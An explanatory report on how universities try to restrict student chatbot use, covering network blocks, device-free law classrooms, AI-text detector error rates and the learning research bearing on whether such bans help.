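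Denver's public schools blocked ChatGPT on all school devices and Wi-Fi over safety and data concerns, according to NewsNation's *Denver Public Schools blocks ChatGPT over safety, data concerns*. Universities have less control than school districts over the devices students use, because most university students bring their own.

A campus network blocks a website by refusing to connect to its addresses. This works only for traffic that passes through the university's equipment. A phone on mobile data connects through the phone company and can share that connection with a laptop. One Tulane student switched to the mobile network during the outage and kept generating practice exam questions. Even on campus Wi-Fi, a virtual private network (VPN) can hide the destination by sending encrypted traffic through a computer elsewhere. Students also do much of their take-home work at home, off the campus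 network.

A block by the chatbot's provider avoids these gaps. In June 2025, several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, switched off photo recognition in their chatbots during the hours of the *gaokao*, the national college entrance exam, which about 13 million students take. A candidate who had smuggled in a phone could not photograph a question and have one of these chatbots answer it, even by changing networks, because the function was off in the service itself.

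The freeze was an extra precaution at an exam where invigilators already watch the candidates and phones are forbidden. It also depended on competing companies cooperating, and the hours were short and fixed for the whole country. University coursework has none of these features. Students may spend three weeks on an essay, and a provider could not switch off writing help for one class without identifying its students or cutting off everyone else. Students could also use another company's chatbot or a model running on their own computer.

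### Chicago's laptop-free first year

A device ban is easier to enforce because a teacher can see whether a laptop is open. The University of Chicago Law School is piloting one across its first-year core courses in 2026–27. Students may not use laptops, tablets or phones in any section of nine courses, including contracts, torts, property and criminal law. The school announced the policy on 9 July 2026 (University of Chicago Law School, *AI Hub*, 2026).

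The pilot has three exceptions. Professors can appoint "scribes", students who take notes on a device for the whole class. They can also allow devices for a particular activity, such as a poll. And the school will accommodate disabilities as the law requires, "as appropriate for the program of study". Exams in these courses take place in class, without access to the internet, electronic files or apps. The exam rule doesn't require handwriting, so students could type on locked-down laptops.

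The school also emphasises the Socratic method, in which a professor calls on a student to explain a case and tests the answer with further questions. A student with an open laptop could put those questions to a chatbot. William Hubbard, who chairs the school's AI committee, told the Daily Journal that it was better to design the classroom so that students cannot use AI than to prohibit it and struggle to enforce the rule.

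This policy covers the classroom and the exam hall but not preparation for class. A student can still have a chatbot summarise the assigned cases and skip reading them. The Socratic questions and the closed exam are meant to discourage this, since a student who relies on a summary may be unable to answer a second or third question. Whether they succeed depends on how often each student expects to be called on and how well the exam distinguishes understanding from memorised summaries. The school's statement doesn't include data on either point.

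Chicago's statement welcomes some use of AI outside class, such as asking it to clarify background concepts before class or to write practice problems. In University of Chicago Law School's *UChicago Law Unveils New AI Strategy*, Hubbard also approves of students giving a chatbot their class notes so that it can quiz them. The distinction is between AI use that increases the student's effort and use that replaces it.

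First-year students also learn to work with AI in their legal research and writing course, partly because many will need it in summer jobs. They write without AI throughout the year. The school reasons that students cannot supervise a chatbot's writing until they can write themselves. They also use AI for research, revision and preparing oral arguments, and instructors review both the writing and the use of AI with them. After the core courses, closed exams and no-device classrooms become defaults that teachers of electives can change.

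The law school bases its device ban on its own experience and on what it calls an emerging scholarly consensus that in-person engagement helps learning and reliance on devices inhibits reflection. Professors and students in earlier no-device classes reported better discussions, but this is weak evidence because those professors chose the rule and presumably believed in it. Randomised trials of classroom laptop bans can test the claim more directly.

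The University of Texas at Austin law school's memo *AI and Legal Education* (2026) warns that students who use AI as a shortcut to a superficial understanding risk "cognitive de-skilling". The school has called on teachers to use Socratic-style questions and to treat class time as the only setting where they can be certain that a student is learning without AI, according to the ABA Journal's *University of Chicago Law School restricts AI, bans personal devices for 1Ls*. Princeton has instead begun supervising all its exams in person.

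TaxProf Blog's *Toronto Law’s Laptop-Free Classrooms Have an AI Twist* reports that the University of Georgia's law school has made its first-year classrooms laptop-free, alongside a separate AI policy. At the University of Toronto's law school, individual instructors decide whether to ban laptops, and the faculty's framework sets common expectations for classes that do. The faculty's main argument, which would have applied equally before ChatGPT, is that students who type comprehensive notes don't think deeply about the material or join in the discussion.

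To make up for lost notes, Toronto requires each laptop-free class to provide AI-generated notes, a rota of student typists, or slides and similar records. In a survey by the Students' Law Society, 76% of respondents disagreed that the policy would benefit their education and 77% expected it to be ineffective. More than a third of the school's students took part, but those who disliked the policy had more reason to respond. Their answers were also predictions of the policy's effects.

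### The disability objection

Some students can't easily manage without a device. A student with a hand injury may be unable to write by hand for an hour, one with dyslexia may depend on a spellchecker, and a blind student may use software that reads text aloud. Anderson (2026), who teaches first-year writing, warns that restricting classrooms to analogue writing brings back old problems of disability and access. Anderson also objects that in-class essays limit students' capacity for longer writing.

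The schools reply that they make exceptions, which can work well for students who have documentation and ask early. But if nobody else may use a laptop, a student who uses one in effect discloses a disability to the class. Students without a formal diagnosis, perhaps because an assessment is expensive, may get no exception. Concerns about accommodations also appeared in the Toronto students' comments.

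Scribes and shared notes answer part of this objection. In a Chicago classroom with several scribes, an open laptop no longer marks its owner as disabled. Every student in the class gets Toronto's shared record, so someone who struggles to write by hand doesn't have to justify needing it. But a student who must enlarge text on a screen or read live captions during the discussion still needs an individual exception. Chicago's wording also leaves room for disagreement about which accommodations are "appropriate for the program of study". How serious the problem is depends on how many students ask for exceptions, how quickly the school decides and how many requests it refuses, and the published policies give no figures.

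Bans on AI use raise the same difficulty. Ansari notes that a blanket ban can take away tools that some students rely on as assistive technology. Berkeley's rule prohibits students, including those with dyslexia, from using AI to correct grammar unless the instructor or the university's disability office makes an exception.

### Banning chatbots and paying for them

Universities are buying chatbots for their students while teachers forbid them in some courses. The University of South Carolina provides ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, to all students and faculty, according to its *Division of IT boosts campus connectivity*. The University of Chicago made a deal with Anthropic in June 2026 to provide Claude to everyone on campus, a month before its law school announced the device ban. In an October essay quoted in *Hubbard* (Speck, 2026), Hubbard defends doing both, arguing that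 students should build foundations such as critical reading and argument without AI's shortcuts, and use AI elsewhere when it makes the work more engaging or challenging.

A university can license a chatbot and still ban its use for some tasks, as long as students know which policy applies. The licence deals with cost and privacy, since students who can't afford a subscription get the same tool as richer classmates, under terms the university has negotiated. Ansari reports that Uppsala University in Sweden requires free access to approved tools whenever a course expects students to use AI. A use ban sets out which tasks students must do alone. But a licence also makes the chatbot easy to reach during every assignment, including those where a teacher has banned it, and the university's logo on it may suggest approval.

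Teachers at the University of Colorado objected to the timing of such a licence. The university had planned to give ChatGPT Edu to staff and students on its four campuses in spring 2026. After its Faculty Council warned that a mid-semester launch would disrupt teaching, the university kept 31 March as the launch date for staff but postponed student access to 14 August, according to CU Connections' *ChatGPT Edu access delayed for students*. Its leaders also endorsed teachers' right to set the rules in their own classrooms.

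Axios' *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* reports that many teachers said the university had made the agreement without enough input from them and without giving them the time, money and support to adapt their courses. Lori Emerson, a professor of media studies at the Boulder campus, had broader objections, including privacy, bias and possible harm to students' mental health. She said a delay used only to write guidelines would not address them.

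The postponement gave teachers a summer to rewrite assignments and syllabuses. Students could still open the free version of ChatGPT or any other chatbot in the meantime, so the postponement did not block access. As before, each course's rules determined whether students were allowed to use one.

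## Can a ban on take-home use be enforced?

Teachers who ban chatbots from take-home work usually see only the finished text and have to infer how the student wrote it, so many use detection software. The best current detectors rarely mistake a person's prose for a chatbot's, but a high score doesn't prove that a student broke a rule. In two large American samples, about half of the people subject to a ban appear to have ignored it.

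### How detectors score a text

A detector estimates how closely a text resembles the output of a language model. The simplest detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat very predictable prose as a sign of AI. Others compare several such measures, or the predictions of more than one model. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes a third type, which learns patterns that distinguish human from AI text by training on large collections of both.

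People also write predictable prose, especially in a second language or in technical fields with standard phrases. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the limit this puts on any detector. Suppose half of all essays come from people and half from chatbots, and an ideal detector knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text. Its lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

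where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if people and chatbots produce the same texts equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. If TV is 0.9, even the ideal detector is wrong 5% of the time. A longer text may contain more evidence and so raise TV.

A result such as "98% AI-generated" is also easy to misread. It may be a probability, the share of sentences that look like AI, or an internal score converted to a percentage. Even if a chatbot produced some of the wording, the teacher must still establish what the student did and whether the rules forbade it, since the student may have used a permitted grammar tool. An essay's wording doesn't show who thought of its thesis, so a detector can't enforce the parts of Berkeley Law's ban that cover conceptualising and outlining.

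### Error rates in independent tests

Detectors can wrongly flag human writing (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative), and early ones did both. In summer 2023, a team at Temple University tested the detector from Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used. The team found the detector "incredibly inaccurate", Gecker reported for the Associated Press. It was best at recognizing human work, inconsistent on chatbot text and worst on mixtures of the two.

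The best commercial detectors did much better two years later. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them and an older open-source model, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages, ranging from novels and news to restaurant reviews, and matching AI versions from four chatbots. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of AI passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged up to about 2% of human passages and missed up to 7% and 5% of AI passages, respectively. RoBERTa wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers set each detector's cut-off score using the same passages they tested it on.

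Epoch AI, a research group, tested versions of three detectors available in June 2026 at their default settings. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. Of 297 passages that chatbots wrote from a short, plain prompt, Pangram missed none, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one.

Neither test used student coursework, and the human passages in the second came from established authors. Results for students' own work are less consistent. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) tested 13 detectors on more than 280,000 samples of coursework, theses and engineering code. The detectors performed acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short assignments and code, and their errors disproportionately affected science and engineering students, whose technical writing is formulaic. *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify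 amount of AI content* (Luckhurst, 2026) describes a smaller test of 81 essays, in which Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays but misjudged how much of the mixed ones was AI-written.

Mixed work is probably more common than wholly AI-written work. In the British survey, twice as many students had edited generated text before using it as had pasted it in directly. Detectors often flag text even after light AI editing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts edited this way, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Whether these flags are errors depends on the course's rule. They would be correct at Berkeley Law, but an instructor who allows AI grammar correction and acts on them would be accusing students of something permitted.

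### Students who write in a second language

The most worrying result from 2023 was that detectors often mistook the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, Schnell recounts. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. The same detectors were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The essays that all seven misjudged had unusually predictable wording, as one would expect from writers with a limited vocabulary.

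Later tests of the better detectors are more reassuring. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played much part, and its error rate was no higher for international applicants. A 2024 study of essays for the Graduate Record Examination, which Schnell contrasts with Liang's, also found no bias against non-native speakers, but it used detectors built specifically for that exam.

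False positive rates vary widely between detectors. Park and colleagues tested 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT. Four flagged fewer than 1% of the manuscripts as AI-written, and six flagged more than 88%. The study had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so it doesn't directly measure bias against non-native speakers. Style also affected the results, even when the author and content stayed the same. After professional editors improved the English, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%.

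*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin has said that its detector treats native and non-native writers of English differently only in texts under 300 words. That paper also discusses fears that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but the evidence for this is so far anecdotal.

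Two blog posts for the Higher Education Policy Institute, *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) and *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do), still rely on the 61% figure. The figure is a poor guide to the best commercial detectors of 2026, though a teacher who pastes an essay into an old or free detector may still get results that bad.

### How many flags are wrong

The likelihood that a flagged student used AI depends on how many students used it, as well as on the detector's error rate. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 essays.

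| Essays written by AI | AI essays flagged | AI essays missed | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 100 | 10 | 2% |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 20 | 18 | 18% |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 10 | 19 | 32% |

With half the essays written by AI, a flag is almost always right. At 5%, nearly one flagged student in three is innocent, although the detector hasn't changed. In general, if *p* is the share of AI-written essays, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of human essays it wrongly flags, the probability that a flag is right is

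*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Teachers seldom know *p*. The 12% of British students who had pasted AI text into assessed work may not have done so in every essay. If only pasted text counts, the lower rows may therefore be closer to an ordinary essay course.

A university can reduce false accusations by requiring a higher score before the detector flags an essay, but the detector will then miss more AI writing. Jabarian and Imas suggest first setting the highest acceptable false-positive rate, which they call a policy cap. In their test, only Pangram met a 0.5% cap without missing much more AI text. With that cap and the same 80% catch rate, the bottom row would have about five wrong flags instead of 19.

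Small error rates also add up over a degree. If a detector has a 2% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, an honest student who submits 20 essays has a 33% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. The errors may not be independent, because a student whose writing is mistaken for AI output once is likely to have it mistaken again. In that case, fewer students would be falsely flagged, but those students would be flagged more often.

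### What happens to accused students

In spring 2023 a professor at Texas A&M wrongly accused an entire class of using ChatGPT on its final assignments. Gecker reported that most of the students later cleared their names. According to *Accused* (Gorichanaz, 2023), the professor had relied on ChatGPT itself, which labelled the students' work as AI-generated. A chatbot will answer when asked whether it wrote a text, but it cannot reliably recognise its own output. The case shows how badly a teacher can misuse a chatbot, but it is not evidence about purpose-built detectors.

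Gorichanaz collected 49 Reddit threads, from December 2022 to June 2023, by college students accused of using ChatGPT. Thirty-eight students said the accusation was false and 11 admitted using it. These figures don't give a rate of false accusations, because students with a grievance are more likely to post, nobody checked their accounts, and commenters often advised students to deny everything, guilty or not. The threads are better evidence of what an accusation is like. Many students described anxiety, fear or defeat, and they prepared as if for a trial, collecting notes, outlines and the version history of their documents. Those who had kept no drafts had little evidence to offer. Even some who expected to be believed thought the teacher would trust them less afterwards.

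British complaints have been checked more carefully, because an outside body examined them. Aformeziem reports that in July 2025 the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales published summaries of four cases about AI accusations, three of which it had upheld at least in part. One student told a misconduct panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language, and the panel recorded this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. Another had not seen the evidence before the hearing. An autistic student was penalised and cleared only on reconsideration, although the software that flagged their work had already wrongly flagged an earlier piece. These cases show panels failing to apply ordinary safeguards once a detector had produced a score, though four cases are too few to show how often this happens.

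Detectors can also burden students who are never accused. An Arizona State University student told Gecker about running every assignment through a detector and rewriting paragraphs that it wrongly attributed to AI. In China, many universities set warning thresholds of 20% to 40% AI content for undergraduate theses. Some students there complain of repeated revisions, retests and extra expense (Hu and Zhang, 2026, *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives*).

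### Universities that switched detectors off

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023. According to Do, the university had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin the previous year, so the company's stated false-positive rate of 1% implied about 750 false flags. This was a projection from that rate, and nobody had found 750 wrongly accused students.

According to Aformeziem, the University of California's campuses in Los Angeles and San Diego stopped using AI detection in 2024, followed by the University of Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026. Waterloo's reasons were that detection is unreliable and could lead to wrongful accusations.

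The latest tests weaken the argument that detectors are unreliable, at least for long texts and the best detectors. But it is still hard to prove that a student used a chatbot. Plagiarism software shows the copied source, which the student and the panel can read for themselves. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that a detector gives a score with nothing comparable to check. However, a university that drops its detector but keeps its ban on use needs another way to enforce it.

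### Whether students obey the rules

The best evidence on compliance comes from the master's applicants, who all had to sign a statement that they had received no prohibited help. From 2023, the statement explicitly ruled out generative AI. Isley and colleagues found that in the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified with high confidence as AI-written. The share was 39% among domestic applicants and 69% among international ones. The researchers counted only essays that were mainly AI-written, so the true rate of rule-breaking was probably higher.

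The figure comes from a programme that relied on a signed promise and did not systematically screen essays for AI. Applicants competing for a place may behave differently from students writing for a teacher they know. Staff were only moderately good at spotting the AI essays. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have rated the AI one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

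A study of coursework at Purdue University in Indiana found a similar figure. In *Argus*, Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) describe software that examines the style of students' code and the saved record of how they wrote it. In spring 2026, three members of staff separately reviewed the most suspicious cases in a large programming course, then agreed on a verdict. They found strong evidence of AI use in at least one assignment for 267 of 584 students, or 46%. The software found very little in work from the same course in 2020 and 2022, which suggests few false alarms. There is no independent record of who used AI, but the flagged students also scored lower in supervised exams.

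Clearer rules should at least prevent accidental violations. In pre-ChatGPT research reviewed by Gorichanaz, most students who had cheated said they would not have done so if they had known it was cheating, though they had an obvious reason to say that. At UBC, far more students reported clear expectations in the later survey, but students who knew the rules may still have broken them.

The evidence that honour codes or pledges reduce chatbot use is weaker still. The statement the applicants signed was much like a pledge, and most of them broke it, but even more might have used AI without it. A proper test would randomly choose some sections of a course to sign a pledge and compare their students' work with that of the other sections.

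Enforcement also depends on teachers being willing to act. In some older studies that Gorichanaz cites, more than 40% of instructors had ignored cheating they detected. Their reasons included weak evidence, the time a case takes and fear of legal challenge. AI makes the evidence weaker, which may help explain why so few Harvard professors had referred a case to the honor council.

### A score as one sign among several

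The case for keeping detectors is that they can help teachers decide which essays to check. Lucky Atamhenwan, who ran the Turnitin test on 81 essays, told Times Higher Education that a score alone doesn't prove misconduct but that a high one, especially above 60%, should count as a key indicator. Do, who runs an education technology company, similarly thinks a score can justify a closer look but never a finding of misconduct. The San José State University library advises teachers not to rely on detectors and recommends checking the sources, comparing the essay with the student's earlier work and meeting the student to discuss it.

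A second piece of evidence can make wrong suspicions much rarer. In the 5% example, 59 essays were flagged, 40 written by AI and 19 by students. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 80% of the students who submitted AI essays cannot explain their argument in a meeting, compared with 10% of the honest students. Then 32 guilty students and about two innocent ones would remain under suspicion, and the share of wrong suspicions would fall from 32% to about 6%.

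The calculation assumes that the two kinds of evidence fail independently. A nervous student working in a second language might both trigger a poor detector and do badly in the meeting, in which case the meeting would offer less protection than it seems to. Schnell also points out that time pressure and verbal fluency affect how well people answer. But a teacher in a meeting can rephrase a question or follow up on a surprising answer, and so learn more about the student's understanding than the text alone can show.

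These checks take time. At Purdue, each of the three reviewers spent about eight hours on the cases, with a median of about a minute and a half per student. They found too little evidence to pursue four of the 150 students with the highest scores. Some of these cases had innocent explanations, such as code copied from the assignment description. The reviewers could work this quickly because the course automatically saved each student's progress. Most essay courses have no such record unless the teacher collects drafts. Meeting each of the 59 flagged students for 20 minutes would take nearly 20 hours.

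## Why doing the work oneself should matter

Even a perfectly enforced ban protects learning only if students learn something from doing the work themselves that they would miss with a chatbot. Hubbard's principle of "no shortcuts" for Chicago's law students, in the essay that Speck quotes, rests on that assumption. Psychologists have good evidence that some kinds of effort make learning last longer. It is less certain that chatbots remove that effort, or that a ban would restore it.

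### Difficulties that help

Some conditions slow students down during practice but help them remember more later. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, call these "desirable difficulties". Their examples are spacing out study sessions, mixing topics, varying the conditions of practice, and taking tests instead of rereading.

In *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught students to calculate the volumes of four solids. Some students practised one solid at a time, and others mixed them in random order. Those who practised one solid at a time solved more problems during practice, but a week later they solved 20% of new problems, compared with 63% for the students who had mixed them. One explanation is that students who keep switching have to recall the method for each problem, whereas students who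 repeat a method already have it in mind.

Bjork and Bjork distinguish a memory's retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now, from its storage strength, which is how firmly it connects with other things the person knows. Current performance depends only on retrieval strength, which rises quickly with repetition. Storage strength slows forgetting, but practice adds little to it while the material is still fresh in mind. On this account, a student who has a chatbot's answer open on the screen benefits little from using it, because the student doesn't have to retrieve anything.

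Many difficulties are not "desirable", because they don't help at all. Bjork and Bjork stress that a difficulty helps only if the learner has the background knowledge to deal with it. A student who can't begin a problem sheet gains little from staring at it for two hours, so the theory also supports helping some students.

### Retrieving and generating answers

Retrieval practice means recalling material from memory instead of looking at it again. In the second experiment in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 180 undergraduates studied a short passage about the sun or sea otters over four periods. They spent each period either reading the passage or writing down what they could remember, without feedback. Half of each group took a final test after five minutes, and the other half after a week.

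| How students spent the four periods | Recalled after five minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Four reading | 83% | 40% |
| Three reading, one recalling | 78% | 56% |
| One reading, three recalling | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read the passage went through it about 14 times, compared with three or four times for those who mostly recalled it. They also expected to remember it best, rating their likely memory after a week at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for those who mostly recalled it. A teacher who chose a method by testing the class after five minutes, or a student who chose by confidence, would have picked the worst one for the long term.

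Students' own accounts of how much they learn with a chatbot need checking. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) describes how students often take effort as a sign that they are learning badly and prefer easier activities. Some are aware of the problem, though, as 41% of the students it reports on endorsed effort or retrieval.

People also tend to remember an answer better if they produce it themselves than if someone gives it to them, which psychologists call the generation effect. Bjork and Bjork warn that a learner who looks up an answer loses a "powerful learning opportunity", but only if the learner could have generated it. Suppose two students want to ask a chatbot for the same proof, which one could find alone in 20 minutes and the other lacks the background to find. A ban would stop both from asking, although the first would miss useful practice by getting the proof from the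 chatbot and the second might miss very little.

Help during practice can also make people look more skilled than they are. *Learning versus performance* describes an experiment in which people tracked a moving target with a joystick, while another person physically guided some of them. The guided group did better than the unguided group during training but worse six weeks later, when it did no better than people who had only watched. A chatbot that supplies each step of a derivation might have a similar effect.

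Writing a research essay is very different from the experimental tasks with joysticks and short passages. The experiments cover many kinds of material, including vocabulary, mathematics and logic, but they mostly measure whether people can recall or apply something they have practised. An essay also requires students to choose a claim and decide which evidence supports it. It is reasonable to expect that students learn to make these decisions by practising them, but the evidence for this is less direct.

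### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a phone, to reduce the mental work of a task. It usually helps with the task at hand, but people may remember less afterwards. In the first of three experiments in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), 172 students copied arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. They could not see the original and their copy at the same time, so they had to memorise the pictures or keep looking back. For half the students, the researchers added a two-second wait before each look.

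Students who didn't have to wait looked at the original 3.6 times per arrangement on average, compared with 2.3 times for those who did. They also finished faster, in 49 seconds instead of 55, not counting the waits. In a surprise test afterwards, they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right places, compared with 7.1 for the students who had to wait.

In the third experiment, participants who had to offload as much as possible but knew that a memory test was coming avoided almost all of the loss. This suggests that students who use a chatbot while preparing for a closed exam may learn more than students who only want something to hand in. But everyone in these experiments still had to handle every picture, whereas a student can submit a chatbot's essay without reading it.

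Chatbots also let people offload reasoning and composing, not just storing information, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out. The paper cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The survey can't show which caused which, since people may trust a chatbot most on tasks that need little critical thought.

Offloading may also become a habit. *Get the unbalance right* reviews research, mostly on reminders such as sticky notes, which found that people offload more than they need to, and more still if they were previously allowed to. If chatbots have the same effect, a student who is allowed to brainstorm with one may go on to use it for the outline and then the draft. That would support a broad ban like Berkeley's, though research mostly on reminders is a weak basis for one.

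### Displacement, augmentation and reinstatement

*Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) adapts a framework that economists use to study automation. A factory mainly needs the finished product, whoever or whatever makes it, whereas in a course, whoever does the task gets the practice. The paper distinguishes three ways AI can change a learning task: displacement (another word for substitution), augmentation (as defined earlier) and reinstatement. Reinstatement occurs when AI makes a new task possible, such as correcting a deliberately flawed legal brief written by a chatbot, and students practise something new.

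In this framework only displacement harms skill, because it removes practice and puts nothing in its place. This is partly true by definition, since help counts as augmentation only if it leaves the essential effort to the student. Teachers may disagree about which effort is essential. A chatbot that fixes an error in a student's code displaces part of what a first programming course teaches, but in a biology course where students write a few lines of code to plot their data, it may just save an hour of frustration. Reinstatement also takes time, so a student who spends an afternoon correcting a chatbot's brief has less time to write one.

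All three can raise grades, so better coursework doesn't show which of them is happening. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticise research that blurs the distinction between performance and learning. They discuss a review of 69 studies that set out to measure learning but reported a large gain in "academic performance". They think this gain probably reflects success on the immediate task.

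### How a grade can rise while learning falls

Suppose a student starts using a chatbot for homework, and their homework mark rises from 75 to 95. The student practises less, and their mark in a supervised exam falls from 70 to 60. The effect on the course mark depends on how heavily homework is weighted.

| Weight of homework | Course mark before | Course mark after |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 72 | 74 |
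| 10% | 70.5 | 63.5 |

These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any course that combines homework and exams. In this example, the course mark rises whenever homework counts for more than a third of it. If homework counted for 40%, the student and the teacher would both see a slightly higher mark, even though the student now knows less.

Chirikov uses the same reasoning to test whether chatbots help students learn or do the work for them. If chatbots helped students learn, grades should rise in exams as well as in homework. At a large Texas university, Chirikov found that grades rose most where homework counted for more, as would be expected if chatbots were doing the students' work.

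Cutting the weight of homework from 40% to 10% makes the course mark a better measure of what the student has learned, but the student still gets 60 in the exam. Learning improves only if the student responds by doing the homework properly. Some students will, because they now need the practice to pass. Others may not do the homework at all, even with a chatbot, because it counts for only 10%.

### The benefit of a ban

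A ban helps students who would otherwise have let a chatbot do the work, and it can hurt those who would have used one to understand the material. A simple expression for its average effect on learning is

benefit = *c* × (*s* × *L* − *a* × *G*)

where *c* is compliance, the share of chatbot users who stop because of the ban, *s* is the share of all students who substitute and *a* the share who augment. *L* is the average learning that substitution costs a student, and *G* the average gain from augmentation, both in standard deviations on an unaided test.

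Take some invented figures. Half of the students substitute and lose 0.30 SD each, 30% augment and gain 0.25 SD each, and the rest don't use chatbots. If 60% of users obey the ban, the benefit is

0.6 × (0.5 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.25) = 0.045 SD

On an exam with an SD of 10 marks, that is an average gain of less than half a mark. The effects on individuals are much larger, since a substituter who obeys gains three marks and an augmenter who obeys loses two and a half.

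If the gain from augmentation were 0.50 SD instead of 0.25, a full ban would have no benefit, however well it was enforced. With the gain at 0.25 SD, a rule that stopped only substitution, with the same 60% compliance, would have a benefit of 0.09 SD, twice that of the full ban. That favours policies that let students ask for explanations but not for drafts. But such a rule may be harder to enforce, because a student who has a chatbot open for one purpose can easily use it for the other.

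The expression also assumes that both groups obey the rule equally often. A student who only wanted an explanation may readily give up the chatbot, while one who has left an essay until the last night may not. If 80% of augmenters and 40% of substituters obeyed, the benefit would again fall to zero, even though most users would still be following the rule.

### Calculators, drudgery and obsolete skills

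Teachers once had similar fears about calculators. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. Plato objected to writing because he thought it would weaken memory, and few people now think that literacy has made anyone less able to reason. The paper concludes that it is still an open question whether chatbots will turn out differently.

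The comparison with calculators has limits. A pupil with a calculator must still decide what to multiply, but a chatbot can read the question, choose the method and write out the answer. Schools also kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. The calculator studies are therefore better evidence about tools that take over one step of a task, in a classroom with a teacher present, than about unrestricted chatbot use at home.

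Some of the effort that a ban protects may not be worth protecting. In *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a forum of 15 scholars, Arvind Narayanan distinguishes essential skills from incidental ones. Arithmetic is essential in primary school but incidental in a university calculus course. As a student in India, he had to use logarithm tables long after calculators were normal elsewhere, because teachers wrongly believed that laborious calculation had educational value. He sees similar drudgery at American universities today.

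Cognitive load theory, which deals with the limits of working memory, makes a related distinction. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) describes three kinds of mental effort. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, extraneous load from the way it is presented, and germane load from fitting new knowledge into long-term memory. A chatbot that rewrites a badly organised handout reduces extraneous load, which should leave more capacity for learning. But Delikoura and colleagues warn that chatbots can also reduce germane load, because students no longer need to stop and think. Whether working out the structure of a confusing article wastes students' time may depend on the course, since in some courses that is the purpose of the reading.

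A more radical objection is that graduates may no longer need some of these skills. In Columbia Magazine's *Chatbots Have Entered the Classroom. What Happens Next?*, Vishal Misra, a computer science professor at Columbia University, compares the old way of training software engineers to training violinists and cellists. "Now, they're all conductors," he says of students who will coordinate AI-written code. If he is right, a drop in unaided coding skill might be acceptable as long as students learn to direct and check the AI.

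But conductors usually learn an instrument first, and a programmer who has never written code may find it hard to spot errors in a chatbot's code. A skill may still be valuable for other reasons even if employers stop paying for it. Zeynep Tufekci, another contributor to the forum, argues that writing greatly expands what people can do with ideas, including examining and rebutting them. If she is right, a student who stops writing would lose a way of thinking. Theories of memory cannot predict how work will change or which skills graduates will need in ten years.

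### What theory alone cannot settle

The theory gives good reasons to expect both a loss from substitution and a gain from at least some augmentation. The benefit of a ban depends on the difference between the two, but the theory doesn't establish the size of either. It also can't establish how many students use chatbots in each way, especially as the same student may ask for explanations in October and finished essays in December.

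It is also unclear what students do with the time they save. A student who finishes a lab report an hour early might spend the hour on practice problems or at a part-time job. A student who obeys a ban might do the work properly, copy from a friend or hand in nothing. The laboratory experiments provide little evidence about these choices, because the researchers decided how participants spent their time.

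Yan and colleagues call for tests of retention and transfer, and for longer studies that account for what students already knew. A test on the last day of a chatbot experiment could be as misleading as the sea otter test given five minutes after studying, in which the students who scored highest were those who later remembered the least.

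## Courses that moved from take-home work to supervised exams

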